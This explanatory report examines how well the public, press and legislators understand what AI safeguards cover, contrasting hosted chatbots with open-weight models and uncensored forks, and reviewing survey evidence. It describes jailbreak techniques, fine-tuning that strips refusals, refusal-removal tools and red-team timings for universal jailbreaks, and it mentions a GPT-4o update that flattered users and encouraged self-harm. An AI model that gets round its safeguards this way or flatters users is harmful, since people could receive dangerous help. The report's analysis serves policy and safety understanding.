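# How accurately journalists and the public understand what AI safeguards cover

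## What AI safeguards are and what it means for one to cover a request

AI safeguards are measures companies take to stop an AI model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or a working attack on someone else's computer. Most people encounter them as refusals, when a chatbot such as ChatGPT replies that it can't help with a dangerous request. Several mechanisms can produce or back up a refusal. One is part of the model, while others rely on the software and staff of the company that runs it.

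Users, journalists and legislators can overestimate or underestimate what AI safeguards stop. Someone who has read about people tricking chatbots may underestimate how much a company's own app blocks. Someone who has seen the app refuse requests may assume that every AI model refuses in the same way, including copies that run on a private computer with no company involved. A government that assumed this might leave a risk unregulated because it believed the industry had already dealt with it. Researchers can check whether people hold such beliefs by comparing surveys, news coverage and test results, but they first need to define what it means for a safeguard to cover a request.

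### The layers of protection

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's preparations for releasing a model with strong hacking abilities. It lists three layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, automatic classifiers around it, and "offline detection and threat disruption", which means finding abuse outside the live conversation and acting against it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that other developers of the most capable models often combine similar safeguards.

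Refusal training comes after a model has learned to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. At that point it has broad abilities but hasn't been trained to withhold them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes how developers usually train a model to refuse. They assemble example conversations in which dangerous requests are refused, and train the model to imitate them. They also have people, or other AI models working from written principles, rate the model's answers, then train it to answer more like the higher-rated ones. Many also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to withstand the attacks that worked.

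This changes how the model responds but leaves its underlying abilities in place, so a jailbreak can work. A jailbreak is wording or other input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: putting the request in cipher, translating it into a language that was rare in the training data, or splitting it into innocent-looking steps across separate conversations. The report adds that many current models resist most of the known tricks, but that people keep finding new ones.

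Filters are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that score the user's message, the model's answer, or both. Some can check an answer while the model is still writing it, and some use the model's internal calculations instead of its text. When a score passes a set threshold, the system can block the answer, end the session or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Setting the threshold involves a trade-off, because a filter that catches nearly everything harmful will also block some legitimate medical or security questions.

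Account monitoring focuses on users more than on individual messages. A company that keeps logs can find a pattern across many conversations that no single message would reveal, and it can close the user's account. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when its systems detect a plan to hurt others, and that the reviewers can alert the police if the threat is imminent. Companies can also check who a user is before giving them access to riskier capabilities.

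The layers affect one another. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk and to apply age-appropriate limits for users under 18. Two people can therefore type the same sentence into the same model and get different answers.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, depict layers of safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but a harmful request has to get through every layer. The comparison applies only where all the layers are in place.

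### What remains when the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users send it requests, so it can filter and monitor these exchanges and update the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the company has published, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

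The downloaded file of an open-weight model does not include filters or monitoring. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. Their claim is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models. A developer can release a filter alongside the weights, which helps prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off.

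Fine-tuning can also undo a model's refusal training. It means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples, and people use it for good reasons, such as adapting a model to legal drafting or to a minority language. A few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs are sometimes enough to remove refusals, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker can prompt the model to write these pairs instead of collecting them. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

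An uncensored fork is a redistributed copy of an open-weight model that someone has altered to stop it from refusing requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. People can download a fork without having the skill to make one, so one capable team can remove the safeguards for everyone else.

Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But it seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. A modified copy of such a model might answer every dangerous question but answer some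 badly, so the absence of a refusal does not prove that the answer was useful.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month and which the company cannot reliably withdraw.

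### The four dimensions of coverage

A safeguard's coverage is defined by which requests, models and ways of access it works for, and how much effort it takes to bypass. No one can answer "Does AI refuse to help criminals?" without specifying all four.

The type of harm matters because companies guard against some harms more than others. Bengio and colleagues found in their 2025 update that companies' published safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. A strong result on bioweapons is therefore poor evidence of how well safeguards cover fraud.

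Coverage also varies between models, even successive ones from the same company. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor refused 59%.

The safeguards that cover a request can depend on how the user accesses the model, even when the model is the same. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through its programming interface, and finally it released the full weights. After that, people could run GLM-5.3 without any of the controls Z.AI had around its own service.

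Effort is the dimension people most easily forget. It ranges from asking once, to copying a jailbreak from the internet, to fine-tuning the model on rented hardware. Bengio and colleagues reported that in tests of models released up to mid-2025, skilled attackers who had ten tries got past the safeguards about half the time. Persistence may matter even without skill. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has acknowledged its model's safety performance can weaken in long conversations.

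### One request by five routes

Suppose that someone wants step-by-step help to break into a company's computer network, and makes the same request in five places.

| Route | Refusal training | Filters | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid programming interface | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a narrower view of the end user |
| Open-weight model on a third party's servers | Yes, if the host runs the original | Only if the host adds them | Only if the host does it |
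| Downloaded original | Yes, until the user alters it | Optional, and easy to switch off | None |
| Uncensored fork on the user's own computer | Removed or weakened | None, unless the user adds them | None |

The consumer app has the fullest set of safeguards, sometimes including ones that belong to the product rather than to any one model. For example, OpenAI (2025) described a router in ChatGPT that passes sensitive parts of a conversation, such as messages showing signs of acute distress, to models better suited to handle them.

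The paid programming interface, or API, lets other companies build the model into their own software. The developer still runs filters there, but its customer may be a business that forwards messages from thousands of people, and Tse and colleagues note that providers see little of how their models are ultimately used. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API, which can override refusals in hosted models too, unless the developer screens customers' training data. Hosted and open-weight models therefore differ less sharply than the table suggests.

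The third-party host is the hardest case to judge from outside. A user sees a chat window much like the consumer app's, but the company that trained the model doesn't control the site. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that developers and businesses will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's API and products. Some hosts may do so and others may not, so two sites offering the same model under the same name could treat the request quite differently.

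A person who downloads the original model may well get a refusal at first, but they can then keep trying jailbreaks without anyone monitoring them. If the developer later trains a better-defended version, the downloaded copy won't change.

The fork will probably just answer. The person is then limited by the quality of the answer and the cost of the hardware. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from those models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Many more people can run smaller forks.

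### How a belief about safeguards can be wrong

People can misjudge how often a model refuses, thinking that a chatbot turns down half of all dangerous requests when it turns down nearly all of them, or the reverse. They can also be right about frequency but wrong about scope, for instance by assuming that what holds for ChatGPT holds for a downloaded model, or that a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents will also refuse to write a scam. They can misjudge durability too, if they know that the model refuses but not that a reworded question or an afternoon of fine-tuning may undo the refusal. Correcting one of these errors can leave the others in place. Readers of a news story about a successful jailbreak learn something about durability but very little about how often the model refuses a plain question.

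The calibration gap puts a number on the error. It is the refusal rate that people expect minus the rate that a test measures, in percentage points:

calibration gap = expected refusal rate − measured refusal rate

A positive gap means people trust the safeguard too much, and a negative gap means they trust it too little. The measured rate should count only requests that a model ought to refuse, since a model that refused everything would otherwise score 100%.

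In a hypothetical example, people expect AI models to refuse 80% of harmful requests, but a test finds that the consumer app refuses 90% and an uncensored fork refuses 25%. People with this expectation underestimate the app's refusal rate by 10 percentage points (80 − 90 = −10) and overestimate the fork's by 55 (80 − 25 = +55).

Averaging the two systems would hide these errors. If about 15% of harmful requests went to the fork and the rest to the app, the overall refusal rate would be roughly 80%, which would match the public's estimate even though that estimate is wrong for both systems. Comparing answers to a survey question about "AI" in general with a single pooled test result could create this false impression of accuracy.

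The gap also depends on how long a user keeps trying. Suppose the app refuses 90% of single attempts and a user makes ten independent attempts. The chance that the app refuses all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If people still expect 80%, the gap for the app goes from −10 points to +45. The 35% is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. A model that refuses a request once will often refuse a close variant, while a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

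## Four views of the gap between belief and coverage

The calibration gap can be positive for one system and negative for another, which partly explains why people disagree about whether the public trusts safeguards too much. Some think that refusals by familiar chatbots falsely reassure people about AI in general. Others think the public and the press are too pessimistic. Defenders of open-weight models argue that models without safeguards matter less than they seem to. A fourth view is that mistaken beliefs, in either direction, are not what keeps governments from regulating. Few people hold any of these views in exactly this form, and any view that no one holds in this form is best treated as an interpretation of the evidence.

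### People are falsely reassured

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group whose researchers test chatbots by posing as vulnerable or violent users, comes close to this view. After they posed as teenagers asking ChatGPT about drugs, dieting and self-injury, the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called the guardrails "barely there" and "a fig leaf", according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. On this account, the visible safeguard is part of the problem because it looks like protection. But in its petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, the group says that the necessary safeguards already exist and accuses companies of "choosing speed and profit over safety".

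Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) covers a test by a group it calls the Center for Countering Digital Harm. The group tested OpenAI's promise to notify parents when a child seems to be in crisis, and almost none of the simulated cases produced a notification. The story also reports that Oregon has sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled parents about ChatGPT's safety, but the allegation isn't evidence of what parents believed.

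All of this concerns apps that companies run themselves. The closest statement about models that anyone can download comes from *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a review of research on AI that runs on personal computers. Sokhansanj writes that scholars of AI policy often assume, without saying so, that AI runs in data centres, where regulators can at least partly see it. Safety measures rest on a similar assumption, that nobody will fine-tune the safeguards away and run the result out of sight. Casper likewise said in a talk to safety researchers, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), that the field's current frameworks grew out of the problems of closed models.

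Sokhansanj and Casper describe experts and officials. The claim that ordinary people make the same mistake is an interpretation of the evidence. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, contrasts the chatbots most people know, which will probably refuse to explain how to make explosives, with altered models that always answer. The mistake is plausible because people often generalise from the one product they have used, but a survey would be needed to show that they make it.

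The same story includes an example from Congress. In April 2026, House members attended a demonstration of altered models, and one of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available they were "on kind of the black market". WYSU points out that people get these models and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are mainstream sites for sharing models and code. This is only one remark by one legislator, but he misunderstood how ordinary the access is even after seeing the models demonstrated.

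### People and the press are too pessimistic

Ahmed also told reporters that the first reaction to the ChatGPT results is that "there are no guardrails". Anyone who took that literally and applied it to every kind of request would underestimate what companies now block.

The best evidence for this comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced "huge strides" in safeguards. The institute's red team had needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one general method of getting round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models. The government calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. Several hours of work would deter a curious or impulsive user but probably not a determined group, and anyone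 who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who did none of the work. The government also concedes that every system the institute tested can still be bypassed in some way.

It criticizes how often speculation drives discussion of AI, but it doesn't blame the press. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, comes closer to blaming the press. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose warns policymakers against "moral panic" and describes child-protection bills as a reflex that follows every new technology. But Ambrose is arguing about what good rules would look like, and wants targeted safeguards and better parental controls.

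Another reading of the evidence is that journalists present each bypass as total failure, because one successful jailbreak is more newsworthy than a thousand refusals.

Ahmed and the British government could both be right if they are talking about different kinds of requests. Developers put most of their safeguard effort into preventing help with weapons and cyberattacks, so protection there could improve while answers to a distressed teenager stay poor. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), CCDH claims that its own tests found a new OpenAI model worse, although OpenAI had described it as safer. Both sides have a stake in the answer, because CCDH uses the failures it exposes to ask for donations, and the government works closely with developers and wants AI to bring economic growth.

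### Unprotected open models matter less than they seem

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a tool that strips refusals from open-weight models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him as saying that it "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann had earlier told NPR that AI resembles a search engine, and that criminals use it because models are tools. On this view, a refusal protects very little if a web search gives the same answer. He also objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, and said that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful alone would "lock in power structures forever".

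Writing for New America's Open Technology Institute, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) make a more cautious case in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*. They want policymakers to look at marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and the public internet. They argue that governments should build the capacity to monitor and reduce that risk but avoid broad restrictions such as licensing requirements or export controls. They worry that a narrow focus on risk will leave AI in the hands of the few companies that already dominate search, social media and cloud computing.

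Open models have also trailed the best closed ones. In August 2025, OpenAI reported in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* that it had fine-tuned its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still underperformed o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level for biological risk. This is better evidence than a test of the original model, since an attacker could also fine-tune it. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the comparison is with the closed models of mid-2025.

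Closed models' lead over open-weight models has since shrunk, at least in hacking. In 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lead at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI treats this lead as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. So even a steady lead only delays others from getting those abilities. In August 2026 Z.AI's GLM-5.3 outscored two leading American models on a test of finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

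Weidmann's comparison with a search engine also has weaknesses. It works for facts, but a model that can carry out steps of a cyberattack does something a search engine can't. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that he worries more about encouragement than information, because some altered models respond with cheerful praise to a user's plan to build a bomb.

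Some people accept that the models are dangerous but still oppose restrictions. A 2026 article in Lawfare calls keeping the models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues for putting the effort into securing computer systems instead. This argument is about what governments can achieve, and it would hold even if open models caught up completely.

The researchers worried about misuse also acknowledge the benefits of open models. Casper said it was hard to overstate how much good these models do by spreading power and enabling safety research, and Sokhansanj describes hospitals and law firms that need to use AI without sending confidential data to an outside company.

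### Mistaken beliefs are not what holds regulation back

In *Great (public) expectations*, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that ministers are becoming less willing to regulate AI at a time when "the public have never wanted regulation more" (Parker, 2025). Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the most powerful models, but about eighteen months later it had not proposed a bill. Yet 89% of people in the institute's late-2025 poll agreed that the release of AI products should wait until they are proved safe. Parker attributes the difference to the government being more interested in getting AI adopted. If so, teaching people exactly what chatbots refuse would add little to a demand for regulation that ministers already disregard.

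Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, made a similar argument about the United States for the research group AI Impacts, after a poll in which 55% favoured a federal agency for AI. Stein-Perlman argued that getting people to care is not the main challenge, but put "helping relevant actors believe what's true" first on a list of what does need doing. On this view, officials' mistakes about safeguards could still matter a good deal, even if the public's don't.

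General support for regulation is also weak evidence that people know about any particular gap in it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs stricter rules may still assume that a downloaded model refuses questions about bombs, and so never ask for a rule about downloaded models. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in the United States, which suggest that state legislators are concerned about children and chatbots, but the bills aren't evidence of the same concern about published weights.

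### Where the views conflict

False reassurance and undue pessimism can occur together, as in the earlier example of the app and the fork. They conflict only when they concern the same people, the same kind of request and the same system.

People can also be wrong about open models even if those models do little harm. If both are true, the mistake does little harm too, and governments have less reason to correct it. The direct conflict is over capability. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, says that top-level capability is now open to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails", as Stokel-Walker reports. If he is right, defenders of openness can no longer rely on open models lagging behind in capability, and have to argue that openness has benefits or that restriction is futile.

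Parker's argument is compatible with any account of what people believe. It conflicts with the claims that false reassurance leads to regulatory complacency and that panic produces bad laws, since both assume that beliefs drive legislation. Ambrose's view that lawmakers are rushing doesn't necessarily contradict Parker's view that they are stalling, because Ambrose is writing about American states and children's chatbots, and Parker about Britain and the most powerful models.

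### What would decide between them

**What people believe.** A survey would have to ask separately about a company's app and a downloaded model. If most people expect the same refusals from both, that supports false reassurance. If they expect the app to answer dangerous questions that it nearly always refuses, that supports undue pessimism. Many people may never have heard of downloadable models, and their guesses would be weak evidence for either view.

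**Whether reporting keeps a test's scope.** CCDH found that 8 in 10 chatbots would regularly help plan violent attacks, which a careless reader could take to mean that chatbots help with 80% of such requests. If news stories routinely lose that distinction, or leave out which models failed, that supports the charge of undue pessimism. Some stories do keep it. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* reported that the study seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour, and that Claude did much better than Character.ai. Stories that repeat a company's safety promises without testing them would push readers towards undue optimism.

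The British government's account would gain support if hosted models refused plain requests at high rates and their refusals were becoming harder to get round, while Ahmed's would gain support if the models often failed with ordinary users who try no tricks. The results may well differ between self-harm and biological weapons, which would support both accounts.

**How much escapes through published weights.** *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found that modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, against 19.2% for unmodified ones. To matter, the answers must also be good and add something that a search engine or a jailbroken hosted model would not have provided. Trivedi and Meysenburg's emphasis on marginal risk looks right if the answers add little, but mistaken trust in refusals is harmful if they add a lot.

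**What the rules rely on.** Sokhansanj's criticism holds if laws depend on a company that can filter requests and monitor accounts. It is weaker if the laws also impose duties before weights are published, or on the sites that distribute altered copies. If the rules hardly depended on safeguards, beliefs about safeguards would matter less.

**Whether beliefs affect rules.** Ministers' stated reasons for not legislating would support Parker's view if they cite growth or foreign competition, but would be evidence of complacency if they say that companies' own safeguards have dealt with the risk. It would also help to know whether legislators act differently once their beliefs are corrected. CCDH's page *Help Protect Kids Online* presents its tests as evidence for policymakers and the public, in the hope that evidence will change what legislators do. A small test would be to compare the House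 members who watched the altered models in April 2026 with similar colleagues who weren't there, and see whether their later votes and bills on open-weight models differ.

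## What the public believes about chatbots and their refusals

No published survey seems to have asked people to predict which requests a named AI model will refuse. Pollsters have asked whether people trust AI or want it regulated, and researchers have studied how people react to refusals. This indirect evidence suggests which mistakes people are likely to make about refusals, but measuring the size of those mistakes would require comparing the refusal rates people expect with the actual rates.

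The missing survey wouldn't be hard to design, because researchers have already run the same exercise on AI models. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) used 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, on ten sensitive topics including weapons, fraud and self-harm. The researchers asked a model whether it would refuse each request, then made the request in a fresh conversation and compared the response with the prediction. A survey could ask people to make the predictions instead and compare the refusal rate they expect with the rate measured from the models' responses. It would need to include the safe requests, because without them a person who thought that chatbots refuse everything would look well informed.

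General polls about "AI" are a poor substitute, partly because people picture different things. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, compared with 8% for robots and science fiction. Pew also found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Many people would therefore have ChatGPT or a similar hosted model in mind when asked about AI safeguards, while others would think of something that doesn't refuse requests.

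### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. Of those surveyed, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background writes each answer. The remaining 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses what words should come next based on patterns it has learned.

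In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) reanalysed the survey's public dataset and found that regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly. On a separate question about how AI systems learn to write, 33% of all respondents said programmers wrote down rules.

These figures probably overstate how firmly people hold such views. The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents with no opinion apparently had to pick something, and random guessing would have produced 25% correct answers. Still, the uneven split between the wrong answers suggests that people lean towards the database answer. That answer is partly right today, since many chatbots can search the web before they reply.

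The script answer has the clearest implications for refusals. Someone who thinks a chatbot follows prewritten responses could easily assume that refusals are prewritten too, and that a programmer has added a rule against answering questions about bombs. Such a rule would apply every time and be in every copy of the program. People who believed this would overestimate how well refusals hold up when a user keeps asking, and would expect a downloaded model to refuse just as ChatGPT does. This is an inference, because the pollsters didn't ask about refusals.

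The same chatbot model may refuse a request but answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of conversations with 15 models to find such cases. Because chance largely explains the difference, Kireyev could compare what users did next and estimate the effect of the refusal itself. For about half of the models with precise enough results, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other models showed no clear effect, and for one of them Kireyev found persistent users retrying the refused request. People who give up after a refusal won't discover that it isn't a fixed rule, as they might by retrying.

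The database answer could mislead people in a different way. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks things up might take a refusal to mean that the dangerous entry is missing or locked away, and so wouldn't expect a little fine-tuning to make the chatbot answer.

But neither picture necessarily leads to too much trust. People who have got a rude word past a website's filter know that scripted rules can be easy to fool, and they might expect the same of a chatbot. A survey could test this by asking people how they think chatbots work and whether they think rewording a refused question would help.

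Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study where such ideas come from. They call these ideas folk theories, meaning explanations that people without technical training develop for themselves. Participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories then influenced how participants used chatbots.

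Interviewees in the United States and India also lacked words for what chatbots do and used human ones such as "thinking" and "reading", according to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*. People who talk this way may interpret a refusal as a decision based on principle. They might then expect the model to keep to that principle wherever it runs, and be surprised when an altered copy answers.

People have few chances to correct these ideas through ordinary use. Pew Research Center found that the most common uses of chatbots are searching for information (42% of adults) and work tasks (38% of employed adults). Few of those requests are likely to trigger a safeguard against weapons or hacking, so most people would have to test a chatbot deliberately to learn much about its refusals from experience.

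### What people conclude from testing a chatbot

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants could talk to it freely through a tool the researchers supplied and flag any problems. They held 551 conversations, mostly looking for problems related to their own everyday use.

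Participants often failed to find the faults they expected. Overall, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any faults. Trust could rise quickly even among people who were sceptical at first, and those who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

The participants' methods help explain why they missed things. According to *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland news story about the project, users often looked for obvious problems such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. Many treated the session as a personal audit and assumed the chatbot was reliable if nothing went wrong. Tolsdorf said ordinary users seem at first to "lack effective strategies for systematically probing model limitations".

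Even a chatbot with weak safeguards may refuse a plain request for instructions on making a bomb. Someone who tests a chatbot this way and gets a refusal could easily be falsely reassured about its safeguards.

A hypothetical calculation shows how little one refusal reveals. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a chatbot's safeguards are robust or brittle. A robust model refuses a plain request for bomb instructions 99% of the time. A brittle one refuses it 95% of the time but gives way to a jailbreak copied from the internet. After one refusal, the probability that the model is robust is

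(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%

The user should therefore be barely more confident than before. The same question is much better at distinguishing a robust model from an uncensored fork. If the fork refused 25% of the time, one refusal would raise the probability that the model is the robust one from 50% to about 80%. But people who test a well-known company's app already know they aren't using a fork.

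But the audit explanation doesn't fit all of the results. If participants had judged the chatbot by what their tests found, those who found faults should have trusted it less. Tolsdorf and colleagues think people tended to treat the chatbot's outputs as deliberate and reasoned, and relied on surface cues, particularly its performance and usefulness. If so, any helpful conversation might raise trust, and a refusal during the test might make little difference.

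The same team's earlier survey of 123 people, *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with this. People who used chatbots more often also trusted them more and saw less risk in them. That could be because use builds trust, or because people who already trust chatbots use them more.

The 2026 study measured how trustworthy people found the chatbot in general, which is a much broader judgement than whether it would refuse a dangerous request. Participants didn't predict any refusals. They tested only one chatbot, so their increased trust may not have extended to other companies' apps or to downloaded models. The rise in trust between the start and end of a session doesn't by itself prove that testing caused it, since ordinary conversation might have had the same effect.

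*Safety Nudges* (2026) provides some evidence that visible protection can reassure people, though this may not be the usual reaction. In the study, 45 people used an extension that warns chatbot users about possible risks in real time. Trust ratings rose for five of them, four of whom attributed the change to reassurance from the extension or to replies it hadn't flagged. However, 27 of the 45 said they had become more cautious or less trusting in conversations where the extension was off. Most of these people seem to have learned about risk from the warnings. The study is small, though, and people may not learn the same thing from a refusal, because it contains no information about the answers that the chatbot does give.

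### How people judge a refusal

People may not take a chatbot's refusals as a sign that it is careful and that its other answers can be trusted. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people evaluate 18 exchanges with an AI system that refused often, occasionally or never. Its answers were a mixture of correct and invented ones. Participants didn't rate the answers from a system that sometimes refused as more accurate than those from one that always answered. They were also more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

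This counts against the simplest account of false reassurance, in which every refusal makes a chatbot look more careful. But the questions in this experiment were harmless, and the system said only that it was unable to answer, sometimes adding that it had found too little or conflicting information. People may react differently when a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied refusals that a company might make for safety reasons. They showed 480 people in the United States a total of 3,840 questions and replies, and asked them to imagine a motive for each question. For example, a question about how to prevent network intrusions came either from an IT specialist protecting an employer or from someone planning to break in. The replies included flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, offers of safer information,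 vague answers that left out the useful details, and full answers.

Participants rated how ethically appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 7. Full answers averaged about 6.0, vague answers 5.3 and flat refusals 3.6. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the motive behind the question accounted for only 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that "what models do strongly shapes what users believe models should do".

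Flat refusals scored worst, so the ratings don't fully support the conclusion that seeing a refusal persuaded people that refusing was right. A simpler explanation is that people like getting an answer. The high ratings for full answers are more relevant to safeguards, because they suggest that users may not object when a model helps someone with bad intentions, and so may not recognise that a safeguard has failed.

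Even this is uncertain, because the questions were deliberately mild. One was "How do vaccines work?" In the malicious version, the user was writing a speech against vaccination. The researchers also checked that no reply contained harmful content, so a full answer may have been reasonable whatever the motive. The results may not apply to requests for something plainly dangerous. The researchers also couldn't confirm that participants kept to the motives they were given.

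Participants also rated how well each reply matched their expectations, but only after seeing it. At the end, the researchers asked which kinds of content chatbots should refuse, which measures what people want. Someone could want chatbots to refuse privacy violations while doubting that they do. Predictions would also need to be recent, since models change. In tests published by FIRE, a free-speech organisation, chatbots refused more than 40% of controversial but legal requests in 2024 and about 25% when the tests were repeated.

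### Why distrust of answers is not knowledge of safeguards

Most Americans say they don't fully trust AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 US adults taken in March, only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Another 49% said only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. Still, 51% had used AI tools to research a topic.

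Reported trust in chatbots is higher in Britain than in the American survey, but much of the difference may come from the wording of the questions. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on health, elections, legal matters and other public topics. A person with moderate trust could choose "somewhat" in the British survey and "only some of the time" in the American one. Counting "only some of the time" as trust would bring the American figure to 70%. The samples also differed. The British respondents came from an online panel, and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good, while Quinnipiac called random phone numbers.

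Neither result shows what people believe about safeguards, because both surveys asked about the accuracy of information. Someone who thinks ChatGPT often gets facts wrong may still be too confident that it would never help a terrorist, while someone who finds it accurate may assume that it will tell anyone anything. A poll on accuracy would count the first person as sceptical and the second as trusting, which is the reverse of how they regard safeguards.

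Users' own complaints are also mostly about accuracy and performance. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) found that users reported performance failures more often than safety, privacy or security risks. A later version of the study, *Characterizing User-Reported Risks Across LLM Chatbots* (Li et al., 2026), found that the other concerns varied by product. Users' reports linked ChatGPT with safety and fairness, for example, and Gemini with privacy. This is another reason for a survey on refusals to name specific models.

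Distrust of AI companies is somewhat more relevant, since companies are a major source of claims about their own safeguards. The Next Web reported a Pew finding that 59% of US adults distrust companies on AI. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), about twice as many people trusted the US government (30%) as trusted the AI company Anthropic (14%). People who distrust AI companies might not believe a company that says its safeguards work, but they could still draw their own conclusions from the refusals they see.

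Half of the 2,000 US adults surveyed for Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) expected companies to develop expert-level AI (systems that match skilled professionals across many tasks) with minimal safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. Of the available poll results, this one counts most directly against the idea that the public is widely and falsely reassured about the industry's handling of safety. However, the question was about future systems, and someone could worry about those while assuming that today's chatbots are well protected.

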